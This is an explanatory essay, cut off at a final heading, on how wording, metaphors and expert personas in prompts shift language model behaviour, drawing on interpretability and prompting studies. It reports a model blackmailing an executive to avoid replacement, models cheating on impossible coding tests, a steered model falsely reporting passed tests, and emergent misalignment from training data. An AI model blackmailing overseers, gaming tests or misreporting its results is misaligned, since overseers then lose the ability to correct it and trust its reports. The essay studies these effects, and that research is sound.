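Any word in a prompt can in principle change a model's output, including a metaphor. This may seem odd when a prompt calls tidying notes "sleep", because a program that predicts text does not sleep and the notes are the same whatever the task is called.

During training, a model learns to predict the next word across an enormous collection of documents, and each word is evidence about the kind of document it appears in. "Dream" turns up in novels, diaries and song lyrics, while "merge duplicate entries" turns up in software manuals. Different words tend to follow each, so a model that predicts well has to assign different probabilities to what comes next. It can do this without taking the metaphor literally.

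Changing one word in a prompt can change how a model processes a sentence that does not contain that word. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 two versions of a message from someone planning a party after ten years of marriage. In one version things had been "really hard" lately, and in the other "really good". The sentence about the party was identical. A model processes text in layers, each of which works on the numbers from the previous layer. In the early layers, the two versions differed mainly at the changed word. In the late layers, the difference carried over into the sentence about the party, and it was very pronounced just before the model's reply.

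That word changed the facts, so a different reply was appropriate. "Dream" isn't supposed to change the facts. If it has an effect, the effect may come from what it suggests about who is writing, and Anthropic has a theory about that.

### The persona selection model

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, observe that predicting human writing requires predicting people. In one of their examples, Linda asks David, a former colleague, to recommend her for a job he secretly wants. To continue this story plausibly, a model needs some representation of what David wants and what Linda doesn't know. They use the term "personas" for the characters that a model learns to simulate. Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, a shorter summary, compares personas to Hamlet, whose psychology we can discuss without thinking he is real.

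This first phase of training, pre-training, produces a base model, which will continue any document. To get a chatbot, developers format the document as a dialogue between a user and an "Assistant" and have the model write the Assistant's lines. Then, in post-training, they adjust the model to make the replies they prefer more likely. Marks and colleagues argue that post-training refines a character the model could already more or less portray, and that users are mostly dealing with that character. They don't claim the idea is original; others had discussed it since at least 2022.

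In the formal statement of *the persona selection model*, pre-training gives the model a probability distribution over characters. Each post-training example then raises the weight of the characters who would have given that answer and lowers the weight of those who wouldn't have. The result is still a distribution, so information in a prompt can shift it again. One can write this as

p(y | x) = Σₖ p(k | x) · p(y | k, x)

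Here x is the prompt, y is a possible output and k is a character. The first factor is the weight the prompt gives to k, and the second is the probability that k would produce y. The sum runs over all characters.

The formula is a simplification, since characters do not come in a numbered list and the model need not calculate this sum. *R$^2$A* (2026) uses an integral over persona states instead, and treats its equation as a description of behaviour that does not require the model to have separate parts for choosing a character and playing it. The weight on each character can also change during a reply. For example, once an answer to a harmful request has begun with "Sure", a compliant character becomes much more likely for the rest of it.

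### A clerk and a storyteller

Suppose that a model tidying an agent's notes can write as either of two characters. A "clerk" adds something that the past sessions don't support in 2 percent of entries, and a "storyteller" does so in 30 percent. These numbers, like the rest in this example, are invented. Under a neutral instruction the storyteller has a weight of 1 percent, so the overall error rate is

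0.99 × 2% + 0.01 × 30% = 2.28%

Now suppose that the word "dream" raises the storyteller's weight to 10 percent:

0.90 × 2% + 0.10 × 30% = 4.8%

The error rate has more than doubled, although neither character has become less careful. About 95 percent of the entries are still correct, so a developer who read only a few would probably not notice the increase.

Detailed instructions could cancel this shift. The word "dream" raised the odds of a storyteller elevenfold, from 1:99 to 1:9. Suppose the prompt then tells the model to merge duplicates, delete whatever a later session contradicts and add nothing. If those instructions are eleven times as likely in a clerk's prompt as in a storyteller's, the odds return to 1:99 and the error rate to 2.28 percent.

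Instructions can also change what each character does. Even a storyteller may mostly comply when told to add nothing. If the rule cuts the clerk's error rate to 1 percent and the storyteller's to 4 percent, the prompt has an error rate of 1.3 percent with "dream" and 1.03 percent without it. The word still does a little harm, but the prompt with "dream" and a good rule has a lower error rate than the neutral wording with no rule. A developer would therefore learn rather little about a long prompt from a test that compared the two words in a bare sentence.

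How much the word matters also depends on how plausible the storyteller was beforehand. Here is the same elevenfold increase in the odds from three starting points:

| Storyteller's weight without "dream" | Error rate | Storyteller's weight with "dream" | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 2.00% | 0.11% | 2.03% |
| 1% | 2.28% | 10% | 4.8% |
| 30% | 10.4% | 82.5% | 25.1% |

Models show something like this pattern. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, use nearly the same formula, with "concepts" in place of characters. They gave Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, prompts containing up to 128 exchanges in which the assistant answered questions as a character such as a narcissist or a psychopath would. As the examples accumulated, the probability that the model would answer in character rose slowly,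 then quickly, then levelled off. A statistical model that adds up the evidence in this way predicted results it had not been fitted to, with an average correlation of 0.98.

However, their evidence consisted of dozens of examples, and a single word is much weaker evidence. They also found that each additional example had less effect than the one before, so multiplying the odds by a fixed number for each phrase, as in the example above, is too simple.

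### Evidence that characters matter

Some of the best evidence for the theory comes from training. Researchers trained models to write insecure code in response to ordinary programming requests, and those models then expressed a desire to harm humans in unrelated conversations. Marks and colleagues explain this effect, called emergent misalignment, by noting that someone who slips security holes into other people's code is more likely than most to be malicious, so the training gave malicious characters more weight. If so, the effect should disappear when the user asks for insecure code, because a helpful person would then write it too. Models trained on the same code, but with prompts that requested the flaws, indeed did not become broadly misaligned.

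Changing the prompts while keeping the answers fixed comes close to a minimal pair, and it shows that wording can determine what a model learns from an example. But the new prompts contained an explicit request, which changes the meaning much more than replacing "review" with "dream" does, and the effect came through further training.

Evidence about prompts is more indirect. Marks and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues that found internal directions for traits such as "evil" and "sycophancy" and showed that both system prompts and training could shift a model along them. *The Assistant Axis* describes a direction that captures how far a model is operating as its default Assistant. Steering a model away from the Assistant end makes it more likely to identify as something else, and some conversations, such as emotional ones, can move it that way without steering. None of this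 work measured how far a mental verb in an instruction moves a model.

### Emotion vectors in Claude

If characters guide a model's output, their states should be detectable inside the model, and changing those states should change the output. Sofroniew and colleagues tested this with 171 emotion words, such as "happy", "calm" and "desperate".

The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 1,200 one-paragraph stories for each emotion, twelve on each of 100 topics, in which a character feels that emotion. They ran the stories back through the model and recorded its activations, the numbers that its layers compute, from the fiftieth word or word-piece onward, where the emotion should be apparent. They averaged the activations for each emotion and subtracted the average over all the emotions. They then removed the activation patterns that accounted for half of the variation in emotionally neutral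 text. This left one vector per emotion, a direction in the space of the model's possible internal states.

The vectors respond to meaning as well as to emotional words. When a user says they have taken Tylenol, activity along the "afraid" vector rises as the stated dose goes from safe to dangerous, even though only the number in the message changes.

A model might represent desperation only to write about desperate people, so Sofroniew and colleagues also used steering. Steering means adding a multiple of a vector to the model's activations while it runs, without changing the prompt. They had the model choose between two activities at a time from a set of 64 and converted its choices into Elo scores, the ratings used in chess. "Be trusted with something important to someone" scored 2465, and helping to defraud elderly people scored 583. Steering with the "blissful" vector while the model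 processed an activity raised that activity's score by 212 points on average, and steering with "hostile" lowered it by 303.

The researchers then tested the model on coding tasks with requirements that no legitimate solution could meet. In an example from Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a summary of the research, the model had to write code that added up a list of numbers impossibly fast. It found that the test lists shared a mathematical property and wrote a shortcut that passed the tests but would fail on other lists. Activity along the "desperate" vector rose after each failed attempt, spiked when the model considered cheating and subsided when the tests passed.

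Steering showed that this was more than a correlation. Across a set of such tasks, adding "desperate" increased cheating and adding "calm" reduced it. When Sofroniew and colleagues subtracted "calm", the model cheated amid outbursts such as "WAIT. WAIT WAIT WAIT." Adding "desperate" increased cheating just as much, but the written reasoning sometimes stayed composed and gave readers no sign of the cause.

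The same vectors changed how often the model resorted to blackmail in a simulated company. An early version of the model learned that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair, and it blackmailed him in 22 percent of runs. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (Goldenberg and Gross, 2026) reports that steering toward "desperate" and away from "calm" raised the rate to 72 percent, and that steering the opposite way reduced it to zero.

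Studies of other models suggest that these results extend beyond Claude. *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) reports that steering worked in the expected direction in all nine models it covers. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) finds that base models encode emotion just as well as their post-trained versions do, which is what we would expect if the representations come from human writing.

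### Why steering is stronger than wording

A steering vector is much stronger than a word in a prompt, so steering results don't show that writing "calm" in a prompt makes a model honest or that writing "desperate" makes it cheat. An experiment on an open model gives some idea of the difference in strength.

Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Bad*, made a vector for a task going badly. They used stories about everyday tasks and instructed the models writing them not to use emotional words. They then gave Qwen3.6-27B a programming task whose tests contradicted one another, so that only cheating could pass them. Without steering, the model cheated in 97 percent of runs. They measured the dose of steering as a fraction of the overall size of the activations:

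| Amount of "task badness" subtracted | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| None | 97% |
| 0.125 | 83% |
| 0.25 | 39% |
| 0.375 | 10% |
| 0.5 | 0% |

On a task where the model normally cheated 41 percent of the time, adding 0.25 raised cheating to 87 percent. The cheating rate of zero at the bottom of the table is weak evidence of better behavior, because at that dose the model often failed to register the failures that would lead it to cheat. In 13 of 20 runs, it kept reporting that the test had passed, even right after a message that it had failed.

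Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues also measured the same state without steering. Over the ten turns before the model cheated, it rose from about 3.8 to 6.1 percent of the overall size of the activations, an increase roughly a tenth the size of a 0.25 dose. Ten turns of repeated failure produced that increase, so one word in a system prompt probably has a much smaller effect. Steering also acts on every word the model generates, whereas a word in the prompt is only one of many that influence the output.

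A large internal change need not produce a large change in behaviour. In *Under Pressure*, Usman (2026) gave a very small model impossible coding tasks and varied the wording of one follow-up message. An "urgency" message was associated with the largest internal shift but produced shortcut language in 3 of 20 runs, while a "pressure" message was associated with the smallest shift and produced it in 11.

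Usman's result is weaker than it sounds. The "pressure" message set a mood but also told the model that a narrow shortcut was acceptable. The scoring counted phrases such as "narrow shortcut" and "visible tests", which the model could have copied from that message. The internal measurements came from the end of the model's replies, so they partly reflect what it had already written. Passing all the visible tests while failing hidden ones is better evidence of an actual shortcut, and only 3 of the 20 "pressure" runs did that.

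### Representing an emotion and feeling it

Sofroniew and colleagues use the term "functional emotions" and say that these do not imply subjective experience. The vectors also track the emotions of characters other than the Assistant. In the blackmail scenario, the "desperate" vector became active while the model processed emails in which the executive begged a colleague to keep his secret. When Claude writes a story, the vectors track its characters' emotions.

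The psychologists Goldenberg and Gross think even "functional emotions" is too strong a term. Fear in a person narrows attention, speeds up decisions and prepares the body to act. They argue that Claude's vectors merely alter what it writes, as any other part of the context would, and that a consistent "fear" vector looks more like a learned concept of fear than like fear. They add that researchers have not found a consistent brain signature for each human emotion, so having a consistent vector for each one would, if anything, make Claude less like people.

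This is a good objection to the label, but they overstate it when they say the model has no narrowing of attention and no shift in motivation. A model's architecture is fixed, but the weight it gives to each earlier word depends on its activations, so researchers could measure whether "desperate" changes that weight. Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues found a change in persistence. At moderate doses, their model still identified the contradiction between the tests but kept trying honest fixes for longer. That resembles a change in motivation, though it isn't evidence of feeling.

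"Desperate" may be a rough name for the cause of the cheating, but it probably has some basis. Subtracting "task badness" reduced cheating more than subtracting "desperation" did. But when Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues split their vector in two, the half associated with mood had the strongest effect of all.

### A direction for metaphor

"Dreaming" is a metaphor, and a model might process it differently from a literal description of the job. *The Geometry of Metaphor* (Li, Andersen and Lewis, 2026) looked for a general difference in how seven open models process literal and metaphorical language.

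The researchers used pairs of sentences such as "The skin is dry" and "The wit is dry". They stored the model's activations for one sentence and copied them, one position and one layer at a time, into its run on the other. If copying an activation made the model more likely to call a literal sentence metaphorical, that activation carried relevant information. Apart from the changed word and the very end of the prompt, copying had the most effect around the full stop after the sentence. The researchers calculated the direction by taking the average activation there for metaphorical sentences and subtracting the average for literal ones.

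Moving the activations along this direction corrected 54 to 88 percent of the sentences that a model had mislabelled, depending on the model. It also changed what the models wrote. Llama 3.1 8B normally explained "icy", applied to a pavement, as "extremely cold and slippery", but with steering it wrote "extremely cold and unfriendly". Across the seven models, steering turned 26 to 52 percent of literal explanations into metaphorical ones, but only 3 to 28 percent of metaphorical explanations into literal ones. These changes required a shift five times the average difference between the two kinds of sentence, so here too steering was much stronger than ordinary wording.

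A model could therefore represent "dream" as figurative in "You are performing a dream" and tidy the files as intended. It might still write more like a storyteller, since representing a word as figurative does not remove its associations. Li and colleagues also used only short English sentences, nearly all with the same simple structure. It would be easy to check where the Claude Code prompt falls along such a direction in an open model.

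### Masking metaphors in training data

In *Metaphors are a Source of Cross-Domain Misalignment of Large Reasoning Models*, Hu, Shu and colleagues (2026) asked whether metaphors help bad behaviour spread from one subject to another. The word "bypass", for example, is used for both blocked arteries and security systems, so a model that learns something about the word in medicine might apply it in security.

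They took about 19,000 harmful answers to medical questions and used a language model to find 49,772 metaphors in them. In one copy of the data they masked the metaphors. In a control copy they masked the same number of word-pieces at random. They then fine-tuned models on each copy, which means that they trained existing models further on that data, and tested them on other subjects. The table gives the share of answers that a grading model rated as seriously harmful:

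| Model | Test questions | Random words masked | Metaphors masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | Security | 47.1% | 28.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | Law | 28.0% | 19.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 18.3% | 15.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | Security | 37.0% | 35.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | Law | 47.0% | 44.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | TruthfulQA | 50.8% | 46.0% |

The random control tests whether masking any words would reduce the harm by making the data less readable. But it is not quite fair, because random masking will often hit words like "the" and "of", while metaphors are mostly words that carry meaning. Masking an equal number of literal nouns, verbs and adjectives would show whether it matters that the words were metaphors.

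Hu and colleagues also found that training models on poetry before the harmful data made the harm spread further. In DeepSeek-R1-8B, the share of harmful answers on security rose from 7.0 to 16.4 percent. Masking the metaphors in the poems lowered it only to 12.9 percent, so more than half of the increase came from something other than the metaphors.

These experiments changed what models learned, whereas a developer who writes "dream" in a prompt doesn't change the model's weights. Hu and colleagues also ran a small test with prompts. They showed a misaligned model examples of good advice and reworded the metaphors in them. When "a journey, not a two-week sprint" became "a voyage across the Pacific, not a two-week harbor cruise", the share of answers in the worst category rose from 20 to 40 percent. When a car's "check engine light" replaced a vague warning metaphor, the share fell from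 40 to 20 percent. The two comparisons had different starting points, and the new phrases added meaning as well as imagery, so the results are only weak evidence that the choice of metaphor in a prompt matters.

### How much the character explains

Marks and colleagues cite an experiment on GPT-4o in which turning a "toxic persona" feature up or down changed how much the model misbehaved. Hu and colleagues reject persona explanations of emergent misalignment, arguing that the internal change other researchers call a "persona" results from the harmful training and so cannot be the cause. This seems too quick, because a result of training can also cause the model's output. Metaphors might even be one of the ways medical training data affects a persona feature.

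Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of a model's behaviour the Assistant accounts for, and they describe several possibilities. On the "operating system" view, the model runs a simulation, and any goals belong to the characters in it. On the "shoggoth" view, the model has alien goals of its own and uses the Assistant as a mask. On the "router" view, which falls between these two, a simple mechanism chooses among characters to serve a goal that none of them has. On the "actor" view, another humanlike character plays the Assistant and could distort the part.

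One of their experiments fits poorly with the simplest version of their theory. They wrote a user's message telling Claude Sonnet 4.5 that it would get a dice problem if a coin came up heads and a request to help poison a city's water if it came up tails. The message broke off just before the result. The model continued it with "heads" 88 percent of the time and "tails" 1 percent, whereas its base model was typically close to even across many variants of the test. The model's continuation reflected the Assistant's preferences even though it was writing the user's words. Perhaps the Assistant's traits affect everything the model writes, or perhaps the model itself has acquired preferences. Similarly, *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026) reports that post-trained models, unlike base models, can recognise their own output, so post-training appears to do more than choose among existing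 characters.

The rival account that best fits "dream" is what Marks and colleagues call narrative. A model may simulate a whole story as well as a character, and the story can take a turn that no character intends. "Dream" could then make embellished notes more likely because texts about dreams contain embellishment, without making the Assistant any less conscientious. Alternatively, if a company post-trained its model on thousands of clean-up jobs called "dreams", the word could become just the name of a task, much as "GPS" became a neutral term for McDermott's colleagues.

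The formula does not show which of these explanations is right, because some choice of numbers will fit any result. The prompt appears in both of its factors, so a word may change the weights of the characters, what each character writes, or both. The theory makes a testable prediction only if characters behave fairly consistently across prompts. In that case, a character's traits should appear together, so a storyteller's notes should be more vivid and emotional, as well as contain more invention. If "dream" led a model to invent more facts without changing its style, a storyteller would be a poor explanation.

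## Experiments on expert personas

Developers very often use persona prompts, instructions such as "You are an expert in law". *What Roles Do System Prompts Really Assign?* (Sampedro Mazon, Yoon and Saad, 2026) cites an analysis of 1,309 system prompts, more than 90 percent of which gave the model a role or identity. Persona prompts are the most direct way to make a model more likely to adopt one character than others. Researchers have also tested them more than any other kind of anthropomorphic wording in prompts.

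Models take on the roles they are assigned. Sampedro Mazon and colleagues made steering vectors for six occupations and compared them with role prompts on two small models, measuring how often an answer fully expressed the role. Steering alone at best matched the prompt on one model and fell about 20 percentage points short of it on the other. So a sentence that assigns a role can change a model's manner as much as steering does. This measure does not show whether a model that sounds like a lawyer answers more legal questions correctly.

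### Early results

In 2023 Benfeng Xu and colleagues introduced ExpertPrompting, in which a language model first describes the ideal person to carry out an instruction and then answers as that person. When the instruction is to list the effects of deforestation, the description begins "You are an environmental scientist" and continues for several sentences about the scientist's knowledge and influence on policy. Xu and colleagues reported that GPT-3.5 gave better answers with this method.

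Aobo Kong and colleagues reported in *Better Zero-Shot Reasoning with Role-Play Prompting* (2024) that roles also improved reasoning. Some of their roles weren't human, such as the coin they had the model play for a puzzle about coin flips. If that role helped, it can't have been by drawing on expert knowledge.

*When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful* (Mingqian Zheng et al., 2024) tested 162 roles in system prompts and found no reliable benefit on factual questions. The effects of particular roles were small and hard to predict, so developers have no good way to choose one.

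### Advantage, robustness and fidelity

Before testing personas, *Principled Personas* (Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) sets three requirements a persona should meet, each with its own metric. Let M(p, T) be a model's accuracy on task T with persona p, and M(∅, T) its accuracy with no persona.

The expertise advantage is the difference that an expert persona makes:

Adv(p, T) = M(p, T) − M(∅, T)

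An expert persona should not make a model perform worse, but it need not help either, because a good model should do its best without being reminded that it is an expert.

Robustness concerns details that have nothing to do with the task, such as a name. For a set I of irrelevant personas, it is the lowest advantage that any of them produces:

Rob(I, T) = min Adv(p, T), over all p in I

A model's robustness should be zero. If a model scores 70 percent with no persona, and 71, 69 and 64 percent with three different names, its robustness is −6 points, which is the lowest of the three scores minus the score with no persona.

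Fidelity asks whether personas with more relevant knowledge do better. It compares the expected ranking of the personas with the observed one, using Kendall's rank correlation:

τ = (C − D) / (C + D)

C is the number of pairs of personas in the expected order, and D is the number in the reverse order. Suppose an expert in history scores 60 percent, an expert in ancient history 64 and an expert in Minoan civilization 62. Two of the three pairs are in the expected order, so τ is 1/3. The measure doesn't depend on the size of the differences, so a gap of a tenth of a point counts as much as a gap of ten points.

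Luz de Araujo and colleagues tested nine open models, with 2 to 72 billion parameters, on 27 tasks that included law, physics, mathematics and logic puzzles. Expert personas helped or made no significant difference on 78 to 100 percent of tasks, depending on the model and the kind of expert, but mostly they made no significant difference. In one of the best cases, Llama-3.1-70B improved significantly on 37 percent of tasks. With very specialised expert personas, Gemma-2-27B did significantly worse on 22 percent of tasks and better on half as many.

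The fidelity results were mostly in the expected direction, but the effects were tiny. Accuracy rose by an average of 0.7 points with each step up in education and 0.8 with each step up in specialisation. Each step closer to the right subject added 0.2, so an expert persona in the exact field would score about 0.4 points higher than one in an unrelated field, a much smaller gap than we would expect between human experts.

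Irrelevant details hurt performance more. The researchers gave the models one of twelve names, or a sentence such as "Your favorite color is green." These details had a significant effect on 14 to 59 percent of tasks, again depending on the model. In the worst case, with one particular name or colour on one task, accuracy fell by almost 30 points. In a regression over all the models and tasks, names and colours also lowered accuracy on average. Larger models were no more robust than smaller ones.

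Telling the models to ignore irrelevant attributes made the two largest models more robust, and they kept their gains from expert personas. The same instruction generally made smaller models worse.

### Knowledge and manner

Researchers who reported gains had often graded whole answers, while Zheng and colleagues had counted correct facts. Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026), in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, proposed that both sides could be right. (They are a different group from the Hu and colleagues who masked metaphors in training data.)

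The study used twelve personas in three lengths. The shortest mathematician persona was "You are a mathematician." The longest was about 150 tokens, or word-pieces, and included warnings about sign errors. On MMLU, a test of about 14,000 multiple-choice questions, accuracy fell from 71.6 percent to 68.0 percent with the shortest personas and to 66.3 percent with the longest.

Some other results improved. A judge model scored answers to open-ended questions from 1 to 10, and the matching expert persona raised scores by 0.65 for extracting information and 0.60 for science, but lowered them by 0.65 for coding. On JailbreakBench, a set of prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, a "Safety Monitor" persona raised the refusal rate from 53.2 to 70.9 percent.

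Hu and colleagues explain the split by when a model learns each ability. It learns facts in pre-training, and it learns tone, format, refusal and obedience to instructions in post-training. Since a persona is an instruction, it strengthens the abilities learned in post-training and interferes with recalling facts. If so, the models trained most to obey system prompts should show both the largest gains and the largest losses, and the researchers report that they did.

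The evidence for this theory is weaker than the paper's title suggests, because the researchers sorted the abilities after seeing the results. They attributed the higher scores for "reasoning" to better formatting and the lower scores for mathematics to damaged logical reasoning. Someone who hadn't seen the results could easily have put both subjects in the same group.

The paper's own detailed results give little support to the claim that personas improve writing. The matching expert persona raised the writing score by 0.10 on Qwen2.5-7B and lowered it on the other four models. On Mistral-7B, scores fell in all eight categories. Each category has only ten questions, so differences of half a point are weak evidence.

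The MMLU result for Llama-3.1-8B is also odd. The score dropped from 68.4 to 46.3 percent, and on social science it dropped from 77.3 to 21.8 percent, which is worse than guessing among four options. For social science, the researchers used their "helpful assistant" description, not an expert persona. They scored each question by checking which of the letters A to D had the highest probability of coming next. A model that picked the same letter almost every time would score about 20 to 25 percent, regardless of its knowledge of social science. So at least part of the drop looks like a disturbance in how the model picks letters rather than lost access to facts.

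The longer "Safety Monitor" descriptions tell the model to look for harm and keep firm boundaries, which is an instruction to refuse harmful requests. That instruction is a simpler explanation for the increase in refusals than the role. JailbreakBench contributed only 79 prompts, so the gain was 14 more refusals. The researchers did not check whether the model also refused more harmless requests. All six models they tested were small; five had 7 or 8 billion parameters, and the sixth combined eight networks of about that size.

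### Deeper answers that are harder to read

Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?*, found a similar trade-off with a different design. They wrote 1,140 open-ended questions in medicine, psychology, finance, law, science and technology, and a library of 38 expert roles. GPT-4o mini answered each question in four ways: with no role, with a short generic one such as "You are an expert economist", with the role whose text best matched the question, and with a role that a second model picked from the closest matches. Claude Haiku 4.5 graded the answers from 1 to 5 on six qualities, without being shown which prompt had produced them.

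| Prompt | Expertise depth | Clarity | Accuracy | Safety | Average of all six |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No role | 3.64 | 4.90 | 4.05 | 4.69 | 4.39 |
| Generic expert | 3.82 | 4.72 | 4.05 | 4.63 | 4.37 |
| Role chosen by text match | 3.90 | 4.51 | 3.99 | 4.78 | 4.35 |
| Role chosen by a second model | 3.92 | 4.55 | 4.01 | 4.81 | 4.38 |

Roles changed the answers quite a lot, but the averages in the last column barely show it because the gain in depth and the loss of clarity nearly cancelled out. The average also depends on giving all six qualities equal weight, which few readers would do. Somebody with chest pain may care most about safety, while a student who wants to know why higher interest rates bring down inflation needs clarity.

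Xiao and colleagues found such a difference. The roles chosen by the second model scored slightly higher than no role on requests for advice (4.40 against 4.38), but lower on requests for an explanation (4.32 against 4.44).

The researchers wrote the library roles to encourage professional terminology, which caused some of the loss of clarity. The generic expert prompt achieved about two thirds of the best gain in depth, with about half the loss of clarity. Answers with library roles were also much longer, and judge models may rate an answer as deeper just because it is longer.

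### Tests on 2026 models

Few experiments have used frontier models from 2026. The most informative, *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2026), tested eight models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. Newer models have since replaced these, and Sonnet and Flash were not their makers' largest models at the time.

The researchers took requests from logs of real conversations in which a user had assigned a role and asked for something substantial. They made two versions of each request that differed only in the role. One pair differs only by the phrase "as a data scientist". This is close to a minimal pair, so the experiment tests wording better than most. They also gave both versions the same one to three constraints that a program could check, such as a ban on commas or an exact number of sentences. A judge model graded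 everything else against a checklist that didn't mention the role.

| Model | Expert depth, without → with persona (1 to 5) | Answers meeting every constraint, without → with persona |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 3.24 → 4.20 | 84.5% → 55.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.45 → 3.83 | 78.4% → 58.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.26 → 3.25 | 74.9% → 58.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 3.28 → 3.80 | 89.4% → 60.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.99 → 2.04 | 89.0% → 58.9% |

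Most models gave deeper answers and more complete procedures with a persona. Claude was the exception, with no change in depth and slightly worse procedures. All eight models followed far fewer constraints, with drops of 17 to 30 points.

In one example, a user asked for a search pattern to find mentions of a thirteenth-month salary in German text, and banned commas from the response. Without a persona, the model wrote only the pattern. With an analyst persona, it added an introduction, a usage note and examples, all containing commas. It mentioned the ban but applied it only to the pattern.

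The size of the drop is still surprising. Without a persona, the eight models met every constraint in 75 to 89 percent of cases. With one, all eight, from a 4-billion-parameter Qwen to GPT-5.4, fell to between 52 and 60 percent. It is not obvious why distraction would bring models of such different ability to about the same level. Perhaps something about the persona versions made certain constraints hard for any model to meet. Breaking down the results for each combination of role and constraint would help to test this.

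Personas also seem to encourage invented detail, though the evidence is less clear. One model had refused to write a medical case study that referred to nonexistent images, but wrote it when given the persona of a "Medical Researcher". In a later turn, it added a journal citation and the signature of a "Dr. A. Vance". In direct comparisons on six of the models, the judge preferred the persona answer for avoiding unsupported specifics only 22 to 36 percent of the time. But average scores on this measure hardly changed, and GPT-5.4's improved slightly. Among the Qwen models, the difference disappeared once Ji and colleagues controlled for answer length.

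They could not establish whether personas made answers more accurate. When they had four models grade the same 200 pairs, Qwen and Gemini rated the persona answers slightly more correct, while GPT and Claude rated them slightly less correct. All four rated the persona answers higher for expert depth, but Claude Opus 4.8 scored them only 0.05 higher, compared with 0.35 for Qwen.

### Why the results conflict

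Some of the disagreement comes from weak comparisons. Luz de Araujo and colleagues reviewed 21 papers that used personas to improve performance. Several did not test the models without a persona, and at least one used a stronger model to process the persona answers, which could itself explain any gain. Fifteen of the 21 tested only OpenAI's models, often without giving the version.

Even comparing an expert persona with no persona can mislead, because a persona adds text as well as an identity. On 3 to 14 percent of tasks, depending on the model, every one of the irrelevant names or colours did better than no persona. A fairer control for an expert persona is another sentence of similar length. Hu and colleagues came close to this when they compared matching experts with the average of all twelve personas. On a small model trained on another model's written reasoning, the open-ended scores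 averaged 6.51 with no persona, 6.73 with the matching expert and 6.75 across all twelve personas. The researchers attributed the gain to the longer prompt.

Personas also make models write more, and a longer answer has more room for both expert detail and mistakes. In the Qwen models, Ji and colleagues found that the gain in depth shrank from 0.97 to 0.36 after they adjusted for length. A researcher who wants to know whether the model reasons better needs this adjustment, but a user who wants a fuller answer doesn't, because the extra length is part of how the persona provides one. Length doesn't explain the broken constraints, since adjusting for it left that effect almost unchanged.

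Researchers also differ in which results they report. Khan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Evaluation of Role-Enhanced Zero-Shot Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, found gains of up to 44 points across 20 models and seven benchmarks. But for each model and benchmark, they show only the best of as many as 24 combinations of role and position in the prompt. Luz de Araujo and colleagues, by contrast, define robustness as the worst result out of six or twelve.

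Random variation alone can produce opposite conclusions. Suppose an irrelevant phrase changes whether a model is right on 80 questions out of 1,000, and each change is as likely to help as to hurt. Such a phrase typically raises or lowers accuracy by about 0.9 points. If the phrases' effects are independent, the worst of twelve will lower accuracy by about 1.5 points on average, and the best of 24 will raise it by about 1.7. One researcher could therefore report that personas hurt and another that they help, even if personas have no real effect. A drop of 30 points or a gain of 44 is far too large to arise this way.

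The 44-point gain probably has another cause. Gemma3-12B scored 23 percent on a set of five-option algebra questions when asked to think step by step, and 67 percent when also given an expert role. The first score is close to guessing, yet the same model got 85 percent on another set of word problems with the same request. Khan and colleagues scored multiple-choice answers by taking the first suitable letter from A to E in the response, with some cleanup. The persona may simply have led the model to present its answer in a form that the scoring program could read.

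Their tests of unsuitable roles raise the same suspicion. In the role of a poet, Gemma2-9B got 4 percent of the algebra questions right, far below the 20 percent it would get by guessing, so many of its answers were presumably in a form that the program couldn't score. Surprisingly, the politician role slightly outscored the best expert role at algebra on two OpenAI models. Khan and colleagues combined each role with a request to reason step by step, and left out models that already reason at length by default, so their results provide little evidence about such models.

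Different measures can also make the same behaviour look good or bad. Hu and colleagues report that personas improve format-following, while Ji and colleagues report much worse compliance with format instructions. Hu and colleagues' judge favoured an email with a subject line, a polite opening and a numbered list, whereas Ji and colleagues' program checked for forbidden commas. The findings are compatible because a model can easily produce a more professional document while ignoring an awkward rule about punctuation.

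Judges can also reward answers for looking expert. When Hu and colleagues had Mistral-7B grade its own answers one at a time, it gave higher grades to those written with a mathematician persona in 68 out of 100 comparisons. With a stronger judge, the same persona lowered the model's mathematics score from 9.05 to 6.10. The persona made the answers longer and added more steps, which Mistral seems to have graded as correct.

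None of these experiments compared a persona with a neutral request for the same qualities. "You are a cardiologist" may produce a deeper answer than no instruction, but so might "Cover the main risks, the exceptions and the reasons for each recommendation". If the neutral version worked equally well, the benefit would come from requesting more detail, and a persona would be just one way to do that. Ji and colleagues already have the paired requests, constraints and checklists needed to run that comparison.

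## Experiments on politeness, praise and emotional appeals

A prompt can treat a model as a person without assigning it a role, as when users thank a chatbot, insult it or tell it that a job depends on the answer. Such remarks affect people through pride, shame or the wish to help. A model might respond to them simply because people do so in its training text. The remarks could change the accuracy or style of its answers, how readily it agrees with the user, or how it describes itself, and any one of these may change without the others.

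### "This is very important to my career"

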